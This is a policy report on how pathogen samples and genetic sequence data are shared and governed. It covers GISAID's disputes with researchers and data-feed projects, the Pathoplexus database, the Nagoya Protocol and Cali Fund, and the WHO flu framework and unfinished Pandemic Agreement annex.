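In early March 2023 Florence Débarre, an evolutionary biologist at the French research agency CNRS, noticed new genetic data in GISAID from the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) had collected the samples in January 2020. Débarre and colleagues in several countries found that samples positive for SARS-CoV-2 also contained traces of wild mammals that can catch the virus. They told WHO, which learned of the data on 12 March. One researcher said in an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) that the findings had raised their confidence in an animal origin from 80% to at least 95%.

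By then the records had disappeared from GISAID. GISAID explained in *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023) that records become temporarily invisible when contributors update them, and that it does not withdraw data of its own accord. Contributors can therefore hide a record that others already rely on.

On 13 March GISAID (2023) emailed Débarre after a complaint from China CDC, which had its own paper under review at a journal. GISAID said she could discuss the analysis with peers, but that publishing it before China CDC's paper appeared would be "scooping" and would breach the duty to make best efforts to collaborate. GISAID also said that, according to China CDC, the team had been in touch only to announce that it intended to publish. About a week later the team posted its report on Zenodo, an open repository. GISAID suspended the authors' accounts and restored them within about a day,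 after the authors replied, but continued its review.

GISAID had a fair complaint that the researchers behind the Zenodo report were discourteous. It had asked them for a response, and its spokesperson said that none of them sent one for eight days, although their report acknowledged the emails (Science Chronicle, *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report*, 2023). The researchers said that some of those emails falsely accused them of breaking the rules. They had also held off submitting to a journal, to leave room for the Chinese paper.

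GISAID's legal argument was weaker. The access agreement does not mention scooping or tell users to wait for the contributor's paper. GISAID's *FAIR Principles* refers to "temporary publishing embargoes", but the agreement that users accept contains none. GISAID had in effect turned the request it made of Tashiro in 2013 into an obligation. It then decided for itself what the clause meant, whether the authors had broken it and what the penalty should be. The authors' only other recourse was arbitration, and the evidence in the case bore on how the pandemic began.

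### Questions about who runs GISAID

A month later Science's *Control issues* (2023) raised doubts about GISAID's leadership. Several scientists had spoken by phone with a GISAID representative who called himself Steven Meyers, and two came to believe that Meyers was Bogner. One was Karthik Gangavarapu of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had talked to Meyers at length and recognised the voice when Science played him a recording of Bogner. Nobody in virology whom Science interviewed, including members of GISAID's scientific advisory board, could recall meeting Meyers or seeing a photograph of him. Meyers did not answer calls, texts or emails.

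Two people recognising a voice is not proof, and it is more worrying that GISAID's advisers could not say who Meyers was. On paper, GISAID had an independent board of trustees, scientific council and technical group, and the German government hosted the flu database. But GISAID itself managed users, and so decided who kept access. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told the South China Morning Post (2023) that it was hard to trust an organisation that behaved in "secretive and punitive" ways. GISAID's home page still carries his tribute to its tenth anniversary as "a landmark in global solidarity".

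### The end of the data feeds

During the pandemic GISAID gave some scientists the kind of automatic feed that Hinrichs had wanted, usually under a supplementary contract. Developers used these feeds to run public websites that tracked the virus. By January 2026 GISAID had ended four of the feeds.

| Project | GISAID granted the feed | GISAID stopped it | Main reason GISAID gave |
|---|---|---|---|
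| COG-UK, the British sequencing consortium | March 2020 | About January 2025; formal letter a year later | Other people used the account holder's login |
| Outbreak.info | October 2021 | February 2025 | The website was often out of date |
| Nextstrain | January 2020 | October 2025 | Few people downloaded its data packages |
| CoV-Spectrum | May 2021 | Updates ceased by October 2025; formal letter in December | Anonymous visitors could retrieve individual records |

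GISAID's *Data-related complaints, 28 September 2025* (2025) announced a review of "fraudulent activities" by a small group of users, without naming anyone or giving details. Its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) describes four anonymous individuals, accuses several of them of spreading disinformation about why they lost their data feeds, and stresses that all four kept their ordinary access. GISAID also released its letters to them with the names removed. In February 2026 Trevor Bedford and Richard Neher, who lead Nextstrain, identified the four projects in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) and announced that members of all four had replied together. Their own post accuses GISAID of rewriting history.

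GISAID's case is strongest against CoV-Spectrum. The developer had promised to display only aggregate data, such as the share of sequences belonging to each variant, and to prevent anyone from reconstructing the underlying records. GISAID's *Individual Three redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) alleges that the website gave anonymous visitors the mutations and metadata of more than 17 million genomes. Mutations are listed as differences from a standard reference genome, so anyone with the list and the reference can rebuild the sequence. GISAID had also refused a request in April 2023 to offer automatic access of this kind. CoV-Spectrum replied in November 2025 that nobody had ever been able to download sequencing data in bulk, but this does not address the allegation that a user could collect the records piece by piece.

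The COG-UK case concerned GISAID's rule that it licenses only individuals. One scientist held the login, and according to GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), staff in another laboratory had it too and called it "our credentials". GISAID says it also traced data from the feed to people who had never registered. If so, this was a plain breach. But the rules gave a consortium no proper way to work on the same data as a group. In 2022 the laboratory had asked to keep GISAID data in a trusted research environment, a secured computer system where approved users analyse data without taking it away. GISAID refused, saying this would undercut "transparent and equitable access", although it would have given more control over the data than a shared password does. GISAID stopped the feed without notice and wrote to explain about a year later.

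Outbreak.info's developer had promised daily updates but neglected them. GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) lists one gap of 46 days between downloads and a later stretch of 37 days when he downloaded the data but did not update the site. He blamed staff changes and technical work. GISAID says he had also agreed to report any problems and never did, but he did not admit to this. GISAID could easily have given him a warning, but it responded by cutting off his access, so the site could no longer be brought up to date.

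The same letters show how GISAID handles an appeal. The developer appealed in April 2025 to GISAID's Compliance Board, which upheld the termination. In May the board wrote to a colleague of his that the decision "was made by GISAID's Compliance Board". If this meant the original termination, the board had heard an appeal against its own decision. Even if it meant only the ruling on the appeal, nobody outside GISAID took part. The letter came from Jörg Paura, a lawyer whom IP-Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against Next Flu Pandemic* had earlier identified as a board member of the association that runs GISAID.

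### What happened to Nextstrain

Nextstrain's website shows how sequences of a virus are related and which variants are growing. On 1 October 2025, GISAID told Bedford that it would stop producing his weekly file. According to GISAID's *Individual Four redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), it did so because its resources were limited and 79 users had downloaded Nextstrain's regional data packages only 88 times in seven months.

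In *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, Bedford and Neher (2025) replied that GISAID was counting the wrong thing, because the file existed to update the public website. They described the packages as a by-product for scientists who wanted to check the analysis, since Nextstrain could not share the data directly. They counted more than 36,000 visitors to the website in the same seven months. They also published emails showing that the feed began in January 2020 and the packages only in May.

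The dates and some of GISAID's own statements support Nextstrain. In an email on 16 October, GISAID wrote that it had authorised the feed only for the packages, but also that Bedford had permission to maintain the public tree. GISAID's accusation also changed. Its first email was about saving effort, but by mid-October it was objecting that Nextstrain had used the data for other websites without permission. Its formal statement in January went back to low downloads, while its home page presents all the cases as examples of "non-compliance".

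Nextstrain had broken GISAID's rules before. Bedford admits posting metadata publicly in March 2020 and says he misunderstood the terms because other scientists were publishing the same kind of information in their papers. He removed the metadata when GISAID objected.

As a substitute, GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and hand over the finished tree. Bedford and Neher disliked this, partly because they constantly change their methods and partly because they wanted to keep their analyses separate from other people's, but Bedford accepted on 27 October. GISAID says he never followed up, while Bedford and Neher say they had heard nothing more from GISAID since their November post. The emails GISAID released have too many cuts to show who let the matter drop.

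The dispute was hard to resolve partly because GISAID has never published rules for feeds. Nextstrain asked whether a standard feed existed and how to apply for one, but GISAID did not answer. GISAID says that it treats all users equally, and it cited that principle when it cut off Outbreak.info. But when Nextstrain asked for the same file that other websites received, GISAID called the idea that anyone is entitled to a feed "unrealistic". The Compliance Board's letter adds that GISAID had approached leading government institutions early in the pandemic to offer them data. Equal treatment thus applies to ordinary logins, while GISAID grants feeds at its discretion.

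An ordinary login does not give the same access as a feed. Hinrichs met a limit of 10,000 sequences per download in 2021. At that limit, a user would need 1,760 downloads to collect 17.6 million sequences, and would still need GISAID's permission to display the results on a public website. GISAID also bans resharing, so nobody else can supply the data.

Nextstrain's GISAID-based tree stopped at 1 October 2025. The team still updates a second tree weekly from open data, but it has geographical gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Think Global Health (2025) warns that a similar interruption in the first weeks of a new pandemic would be devastating, since health agencies would have to rebuild the analysis themselves. It concludes that no international system should depend on a private body that can cut off access on its own. The article promotes a rival design with open but traceable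 access, but its warning about dependence holds whichever replacement one prefers.

### Pathoplexus

Some of the scientists behind Nextstrain had already helped to start Pathoplexus, an alternative to GISAID for virus sequences that runs on open-source software and opened in August 2024. Nextstrain (2025) discloses this overlap, which is relevant when weighing its team's criticism of GISAID.

Contributors to Pathoplexus choose between two settings. Open sequences go straight to the INSDC databases. Restricted sequences are also visible immediately, and health agencies can use them for surveillance, but other scientists may not publish on them as "focal data", roughly the sequences a paper is mainly about. PHA4GE's *Introducing Pathoplexus* says the restriction gives contributors time to submit their own paper. The contributor sets a release date up to a year away (Pathoplexus, 2025), and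 the sequences then go to the open databases. This arrangement is close to what the 2006 letter in *Nature* proposed before GISAID's founders changed course.

Pathoplexus's main improvement on GISAID is that users know what they may not do and when the restriction ends. But clearer rules can also be stricter. If China CDC had uploaded the market data to Pathoplexus as restricted, Débarre's team could have alerted WHO, but the terms would have barred the public report for up to a year. Under GISAID's agreement, whether the team could publish the report was open to argument.

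Uptake of Pathoplexus is still small. Emma Hodcroft, one of its founders, told a virology conference that it held hundreds of thousands of sequences, according to *The 35th Annual Meeting of the Society of Virology (GfV) in Heidelberg*. Most of these presumably came from the open archives, because just over 1,500 new direct submissions were enough to merit an announcement in March 2026, Expasy's *New pathogens and sequences in Pathoplexus* (2026). Those submissions included the first complete measles genomes from Senegal and the first mpox sequences from Angola and India. Think Global Health describes the database as growing slowly and in need of money.

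Pathoplexus had its most important test so far in May 2026, during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus. Teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda chose it to share the first sequences, which Pathoplexus (2026) reported within days of the first confirmed cases.

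## The Nagoya Protocol and its extension to sequence data

None of the databases described so far promises a contributing country any money, or vaccines at a price it can afford. The Nagoya Protocol is the main treaty on sharing such benefits. Governments adopted it in Japan in October 2010 as a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving nature. Gurdial Singh Nijar's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources* describes six years of "intense and rancorous" negotiations between countries that mainly provide genetic resources, most of them developing, and countries that mainly use them, most of them rich. Nijar complains that a handful of governments wrote the final text and virtually imposed it on the others.

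The negotiators were thinking largely of plants. The typical grievance was that a company found a useful compound in a tropical forest plant, patented it and paid nothing to the country or to the people who had known about the plant for generations. But the treaty's definition of genetic resources includes material from microbes, so it also covers viruses and bacteria, though not human genetic material. If a nurse swabs a flu patient, using the virus on the swab may require a permit under the protocol, while other laws govern the patient's DNA.

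### Consent, terms and checks

The Nagoya Protocol is based on national sovereignty over genetic resources. Before 1992, scientists mostly treated wild plants and microbes as common heritage that anyone could collect. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave each government the authority to decide who may use the genetic resources in its territory. The convention's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010), in force since October 2014, sets out a procedure for exercising this authority.

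A user first needs prior informed consent, which is the providing country's permission, given after the user explains what the material is for. Governments can waive this requirement. The United Kingdom and Germany, for example, let people collect most genetic resources on their territory without it.

The user and the provider then settle mutually agreed terms, in effect a contract, which set out how they will share any benefits. These might include royalties, training, joint research or a cheap licence. The terms can also cover whether the user may pass the material to someone else and what happens if an academic project turns commercial.

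A government cannot easily inspect a laboratory in another country, so the protocol leaves part of the enforcement to the user's own country. Each party must take steps to ensure that laboratories on its territory obtained their material lawfully, and must name checkpoints to collect evidence of this. The European Union's Regulation 511/2014, for example, requires users to keep their permits and contracts for 20 years after they stop using the material. They must also file declarations when they receive research grants and when they reach the last stage of developing a product. The United States has joined neither the convention nor the protocol, so American laboratories face no equivalent checks at home, although they still need permission from any country that demands it.

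### One flu virus and its permit

Suppose a hospital in a country that requires permits finds an unusual seasonal flu virus, and a vaccine company in the EU wants a sample.

The company first has to find the right office. Each party to the protocol names an authority to grant consent, often in the environment ministry, whose staff may never have handled a virus. The company explains what it wants and why, and the authority may consult the health ministry before it replies. The protocol requires a written decision "within a reasonable period of time" but sets no fixed number of days.

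The two sides then negotiate terms. This is difficult for the company because it does not yet know whether the virus will end up in a vaccine, and the profits it is agreeing to share will probably never exist. Once the two sides agree, the authority issues the permit and registers it in the protocol's online clearing house, which makes it an internationally recognised certificate. The hospital can then ship the virus. If the company later wants to pass the virus to a partner, it may have to return to the authority for permission.

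Flu vaccine makers have less time to wait for permits than a researcher studying a forest plant usually does. WHO recommends strains in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one, and manufacturers need roughly six months to produce the doses. If a virus's permit hasn't been issued when the experts meet, the virus can easily be left out of that season's vaccine. The WHO flu framework covers only viruses that might cause a pandemic, so seasonal ones fall under ordinary national rules.

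Governments took this risk seriously enough that in May 2019 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked WHO to identify specific cases in which flu virus sharing had been hindered. A count of refused permits would understate the problem because it would miss laboratories that gave up before applying. It could also overstate the treaty's role, since customs forms and courier rules delay samples too.

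The best-known case of a consent law hindering an outbreak response involved Zika. In February 2016 the Associated Press reported that Brazil had probably shared fewer than 20 samples with foreign researchers, who wanted hundreds or thousands. Brazil had passed a new law on genetic material in 2015 but had not yet written the regulations, so officials were unsure what they could legally send. Brazil joined the Nagoya Protocol only in 2021, so the treaty was not the cause. But the episode suggests that incomplete rules can be worse than strict ones, because officials don't want to approve shipments that might be illegal.

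### What the protocol provides for emergencies

Article 8(b) of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* requires governments to "pay due regard" to present or imminent emergencies, such as outbreaks, that threaten human, animal or plant health when they write their access laws. Governments may also consider the need for fast access to genetic resources and equally fast benefit-sharing, including affordable treatments for people who need them.

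That wording is weak, because a government could pay due regard to an emergency and still take three months over a permit. The article sets no deadline and has no rule that silence counts as consent. But it does link speed with fairness, so a country that shares a virus quickly has grounds to expect treatments quickly in return. In *ABS Webinar*, a training session for Pacific island governments, Robinson (2020) suggested such an exchange, of pathogens for affordable vaccines. He added that officials might have to call extraordinary meetings of the national authority to approve it.

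The EU regulation is more workable for users. It lets a laboratory that receives a pathogen causing an international health emergency start work at once and complete the paperwork within three months of starting or one month of the threat ending, whichever comes first. If the laboratory misses the deadline, it has to stop. This keeps European scientists from breaking EU law during an outbreak, but it cannot require another country to send the sample.

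Under Article 4(4), governments can avoid case-by-case permits by agreeing a specialised access and benefit-sharing instrument for particular resources. If the instrument is consistent with the aims of the convention and the protocol, it applies among its members in place of Nagoya. The protocol names no body to decide which instruments qualify. According to training slides from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023), the EU's own 2014 regulation recognises the WHO flu framework as a specialised instrument that Nagoya's rules should not affect.

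Laboratories evidently found these rules hard to follow. In 2018, eight years after governments adopted the protocol, the secretariats of WHO and the Convention on Biological Diversity produced a set of questions and answers on how it applies to pathogens. The convention's *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2018) reproduces them.

### Why sequences strained the rules

Every step in that procedure relies on someone having to hand over a physical object. A government can stop a vial at the border, but it can do little about a sequence file once a scientist has posted it online. Moderna, an American company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, two or three days after the first sequences appeared online. They needed no sample from China, so China had no shipment to attach terms to.

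Treaty negotiators call such data "digital sequence information" but have never agreed on exactly what the term covers. The narrowest reading is the string of genetic letters, and broader ones add the proteins those letters encode or other data about the organism. Negotiators also disagree about whether the protocol already applies to such data. It regulates research on the genetic composition of "genetic resources", and a user who downloads a file can argue that they have never handled one. Some countries closed this gap in their own laws. Brazil's 2015 law, for instance, covers genetic information as well as samples. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, reports that Brazil, South Africa and India were concerned about projects that put commercially valuable sequences online without following the convention's benefit-sharing rules.

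Even if everyone agreed that the Protocol covers sequences, bilateral contracts would not work well for them. A scientist designing a vaccine may compare thousands of sequences from a hundred countries, and most of them will influence the result only slightly. If each country required its own permit, the scientist would need a hundred negotiations before starting, and someone would then have to work out what each sequence was worth. Governments also could not bill the anonymous users of open databases.

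In *Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources* (2017), a submission to the convention's secretariat, GISAID offered its database as a partial solution. It argued that identifying users and monitoring what they do could help governments share benefits fairly. Identifying users would at least make it possible to bill them, but what GISAID called its "benefit sharing mechanism" consists of credit and collaboration, not payments or vaccines.

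### The Cali Fund

Governments eventually gave up on tracing individual sequences. In December 2022 the members of the convention agreed to create a shared fund that companies would pay into for their use of sequence data in general. They settled the details in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, and the Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

Companies in industries that rely on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology and plant and animal breeding, are asked to pay the fund 1% of annual profit or 0.1% of turnover. A drug company with sales of $50 billion and a profit of $10 billion would pay $100 million based on profit or $50 million based on turnover. The rates apply only to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases pay nothing, and scientists can still download sequences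 without asking permission.

Companies also have no legal obligation to contribute. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, noted at the time that the Cali decision contained non-binding elements and that its payment rates were only indicative. Governments may pass laws requiring companies to contribute, but an adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said in October 2026 that none had done so or was discussing it.

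The fund has received far less than the billion dollars a year its designers had mentioned as a possibility. According to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026), it received $1,000 in 2025, all from the British company TierraViva AI. It earned $7 in interest, paid a $10 administration fee and finished the year with $997. By 20 October 2026, its total receipts had reached $7,085, according to *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. This included $5,000 from Prozomix, another British company, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. Two more companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

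Even those receipts probably came from companies too small to be expected to pay. If Prozomix paid 0.1% of its sales, those sales were about $5 million, a tenth of the threshold. The large companies that the scheme depends on have so far given nothing.

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. It can download the same sequences whether or not it pays. Companies also want safeguards on how the money is spent, and they worry about paying twice. A firm could contribute to the fund and then face a separate bill from a country whose law covers sequences, unless that country accepts the fund's certificate as proof of payment.

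The drug industry also objects to the design. Guilherme Cintra of its international federation, the IFPMA, told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on "inaccurate assumptions" about how companies use data to discover medicines. For *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, an investigation for the campaigning news site DeSmog, Sherrington and Healy (2026) found documents in which the federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The industry's complaint has some merit, because a charge on total turnover includes revenue from products developed without sequence data. But charging only for products that used the data would require identifying them, and the main attraction of a common fund was that it avoided this.

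### The 2026 conference in Yerevan

Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met again for COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Three days before the end, the conference president called ministers together to settle the remaining disputes. In his letter of invitation, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, he asked whether the fund should start operating now, with a review at the next conference, or wait until governments had refined its rules. He then put forward a draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*.

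| Dispute | President's draft decision |
|---|---|
| Should companies pay on total revenue, or only on products that use sequence data? | Keep the existing rates; study a charge based on products and services |
| Should contributors get certificates now? | Yes, each year on a trial basis, with a review in 2028 |
| Should the fund pay out before governments adopt a formula for dividing the money? | Only if it reaches $150 million |

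The draft also set up a working group, subject to funding, to develop the mechanism before the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. Countries approved all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), though the final decision on sequence data may differ from the draft in detail. The official press release, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), announces nearly 50 decisions but does not mention the Cali Fund.

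Under the draft, payment would remain voluntary. The certificates are the most useful change because they give companies something in return for paying. But their value depends on national governments accepting them, and the draft only invites countries to explain what acceptance would require. The $150 million condition is unlikely to matter soon, because the fund would need more than 21,000 times what it had collected by October.

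It is too early to call the idea a failure. The fund is less than two years old, and Landry pointed out that the small sum collected so far is not conclusive on its own. But there is no reason to expect large companies to start paying until at least one big economy requires them to.

### Fairness and speed

The argument for benefit-sharing is strongest where a country has supplied something valuable and then waited for the benefits, as Indonesia did with bird flu and southern African countries did with Omicron. Requiring their consent gives such countries some leverage, and they have little else to bargain with once the data are public. The CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned in its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the common fund could become another route for commercialising genetic resources from poorer countries without their consent. The alliance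 wants provider countries and indigenous peoples to have a say in how others generate and use sequence data, as well as a share of the money.

For pathogens, even a fully funded Cali Fund would not address Indonesia's complaint. Under the draft formula, half the money would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. Governments of developing countries would get the other half, with 70% of it divided according to a biodiversity index, 20% in equal shares and 10% by national income. A country that discovered a dangerous virus and published the sequence the same day would receive nothing extra. The payments are for protecting nature, so they would not give the country earlier access to vaccines either.

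Bilateral consent could in principle secure vaccines, but it is badly suited to an outbreak. A country's bargaining power is greatest in the first days, when no other country has the virus, but that is also when a delay causes the most deaths. Within weeks the virus has usually crossed a border, and a laboratory that dislikes one country's terms can get a sample from another. The person requesting the sample also often cannot offer vaccines in return. A university virologist, for example, cannot promise doses of a vaccine that a company may or may not develop.

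The rules' original purpose, conservation, also fits pathogens poorly. Paying a country for the products of its forests gives it a reason to keep the forests. Countries don't want to conserve pathogens such as Ebola virus, so payment has to encourage them to find pathogens early and report them.

The fairness argument therefore supports promising benefits but gives little reason to negotiate them one sample at a time. Terms agreed before an outbreak could give the supplying country a claim on vaccines without delaying the sharing of the virus, and Article 4(4) allows for such an agreement.

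Neither the Nagoya Protocol nor the Cali Fund was designed to keep pathogens away from people who might misuse them. The authority that grants a permit must establish what the user wants and how the provider will benefit. A government may refuse for security reasons, but the protocol does not require it to check whether the laboratory is safe or the experiment is dangerous. A user who intended harm but offered generous royalties could therefore meet every requirement. Likewise, a Cali Fund certificate would show that a company had paid, and the sequences would stay as open as before.

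## Two WHO bargains: the 2011 flu framework and the unfinished pandemic annex

Governments have tried twice through WHO to agree, before an outbreak starts, on terms for sharing pathogens. The first attempt produced a working system for pandemic flu. The second, still under negotiation, would cover any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Both are designed so that countries hand over pathogens quickly and get a share of the vaccines in return.

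### Indonesia stops sending samples

In early 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, announced that her country would no longer send H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, which it had quietly stopped doing some weeks earlier. Supari had learned that an Australian company, CSL, was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had sent the virus abroad without payment and would probably not be able to afford the vaccine. Under WHO's own 2005 guidance, its reference laboratories needed the originating country's permission before passing a sample to anyone outside their network, but nobody had asked Indonesia.

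Even a poorer country that found the money for pandemic vaccine would still have had to wait for it. The world's factories could then make roughly 350 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year, for more than six billion people, and several rich governments had already reserved the first pandemic doses.

Supari argued that the virus belonged to Indonesia under the 1992 biodiversity convention. Her refusal to share samples was risky for everyone, Indonesians included, because WHO's laboratories used them to check whether the virus was adapting to people. But it succeeded where years of polite complaint had failed, and in May 2007 the World Health Assembly ordered talks on a fairer system. The talks took four years. Halfway through, Supari's fears were borne out in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the vaccine and donated doses reached most poorer countries after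 the worst was over.

### The flu framework's two contracts

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The framework is not legally binding in itself, but its two standard contracts are, and they remove the need to negotiate over each sample.

The first contract covers transfers inside WHO's flu network, which links national laboratories in more than 120 countries with a few larger reference centres. Suppose a laboratory in Vietnam finds a new H5N1 virus and sends it to the reference centre in Melbourne. The contract commits the laboratory to letting the centre pass the virus on. The centre must credit the Vietnamese scientists and try to involve them in its research, and neither side should seek a patent on the virus.

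The second contract applies when the virus leaves the network. A vaccine company that wants it has to sign with WHO and choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserve 10% for WHO at an affordable price. There are two similar options for antiviral drugs. The last two are to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either for a fair royalty or for none. WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. Universities only have to consider contributing something.

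Companies that use the network also pay WHO an annual contribution. Governments set the total at half the network's running costs, which WHO put at $56.5 million in 2010, so the industry owes about $28 million a year. Most of the money pays for laboratories and surveillance in developing countries, and WHO keeps the rest for responding to a pandemic. The industry owes more every three hours than the Cali Fund collected in its first 20 months. The main reason for the difference is probably that flu vaccine makers need the network's strains every season and are few enough that WHO knows who they are.

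By the late 2010s WHO estimated that its contracts would give it around 400 million doses of vaccine in a flu pandemic. If people needed two doses each, that would protect about 2.5% of the world's population. This is much better than nothing, especially if health workers are vaccinated first, but it is far from equal access.

WHO has never had to collect what companies promised under the 2011 framework, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver or whether their governments would let them. The Serum Institute had promised a large part of its COVID-19 vaccine output to poorer countries, but in 2021 India held back the company's exports because cases were surging at home. A contract with a company gives WHO no power to stop a government from blocking exports.

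### The gap on sequence data

The second contract covers only physical material, meaning patient samples, viruses and the genetic material extracted from them. The framework encourages laboratories to share sequence data promptly, but a company that uses the data owes nothing under the contract.

This omission mattered little in 2011, when most manufacturers needed a live virus to grow in chicken eggs. In 2013, scientists at Novartis and Craig Venter's institute began building vaccine viruses against H7N9 from sequences China had posted, without waiting for a sample. A company that works this way does not need to sign the second contract. It would probably still owe the annual contribution if it used the network for its seasonal vaccines, but that money pays for laboratories, not for the doses that the contract secures.

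In 2019 governments closed a similar loophole by extending the second contract to companies that pay someone else to handle the virus for them, but they did not extend it to sequences.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

COVID-19 persuaded many governments that they needed a similar framework for other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had passed it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, which was leaving WHO, had stayed out of the final negotiations.

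Article 12 of the agreement (WHO, 2025) sets up a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system (PABS). Countries are to share samples and sequences rapidly and, "on an equal footing", to receive a fair share of the benefits. When WHO declares a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give it rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests, with a target of 20% of the manufacturer's production. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

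The promise is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. Only the 10% donation is a minimum; the full 20% is a target, and the text allows flexibility on the rest. The promise also binds only "participating" manufacturers, those that have signed a contract with WHO, and Article 12 does not specify what would make a company sign. The percentages apply only in a pandemic emergency, an alert level that governments added to WHO's rules in 2024. For the older and lower level, a public health emergency of international concern, Article 12 requires contracts with "options" for access to products but sets no figures. WHO declared mpox an emergency at this lower level in 2024, so central Africa might receive very little if a similar outbreak occurred.

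WHO would distribute the products according to public health risk and need, so the country that reported the virus would have no special claim. This makes medical sense, since the first country to sequence a virus may not be the worst affected. But it weakens the incentive to share, because a country that hid an outbreak could later qualify for as many doses as one that reported it on the first day.

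Article 12 deals with two problems that the Nagoya Protocol left open. It explicitly covers sequences, and it requires governments to stop applying national access rules that conflict with the new system or duplicate it, so a laboratory would no longer need a separate permit from each country. On databases, however, it requires only that the system address both "traceability measures and open access to data". Negotiators have spent much of the time since then arguing over how to do both.

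### Why no country can sign yet

The Assembly has adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but no country has joined it. Governments agreed on the percentages in 2025 and left the details of the system to an annex, including which pathogens it covers and what the contracts contain. Under the Assembly's resolution, the agreement will open for signature only after governments adopt that annex. This condition probably reassured countries that feared the rest of the treaty would take effect while benefit-sharing was delayed indefinitely, but it also means that a dispute over databases is holding up unrelated provisions on research, supply chains and local vaccine production.

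Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time, and three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year. The ninth session ran from 2 to 13 November 2026 and ended without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Three more rounds are due in January, February and March. Governments still aim to finish the annex for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The same Assembly will choose WHO's next leader, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the campaign to affect the talks.

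Even if negotiators meet the deadline, 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so the system is unlikely to be running soon after May 2027.

The September session shows how slowly the text moves. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, describes broad agreement on what should happen when a laboratory finds a dangerous pathogen. The country would assess the risk and notify WHO, and designated laboratories would then make samples and sequences available with a permanent identifying code attached. Governments had not agreed whether any of this would be compulsory. Many richer countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. The EU worries that a country could find a dangerous virus and keep quiet because nobody was ill yet. Others reply that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal populations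 that pose no immediate risk to people, and that a country should be able to assess the danger before notifying WHO.

They also disagree about which pathogens to include. Some richer countries want access to pathogens that could cause a serious epidemic short of a pandemic, but according to Ramakrishnan they will not promise products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country said that benefits should start as soon as a pathogen is dangerous enough to share. That seems hard to dispute, because when an outbreak stays regional, the affected countries need vaccines most and rich countries have the least reason to pay for them.

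Flu may stay outside the new system. An earlier draft listed excluding flu viruses as a matter for further discussion, and in text published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU has proposed that the annex not affect how the 2011 framework operates. If governments leave flu to the old framework without amending it, the gap on sequences will remain for the virus that has caused more known pandemics than any other.

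### The federated and hybrid models

In July 2026 the negotiators discussed two competing designs. According to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a briefing for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, a role for existing databases, and binding contracts. They differ over where samples and data are kept, who may access them, and when a user starts to owe something in return.

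The Africa Group's federated model leaves each country in control of its own data. The EU's hybrid model connects the databases scientists already use and offers several ways to access them, each with different obligations.

| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Go to a reference laboratory; every recipient signs a standard transfer agreement | Go through the WHO-coordinated laboratories; every recipient signs a shipping agreement |
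| Sequences | Stay in national or regional databases, which users reach through a WHO hub | Go to existing databases that WHO recognises |
| Registration | Every user registers once with the hub | Some databases require it; others allow anonymous use |
| Downloads of raw sequences | Only if the contributing country permits them | Depend on the database |
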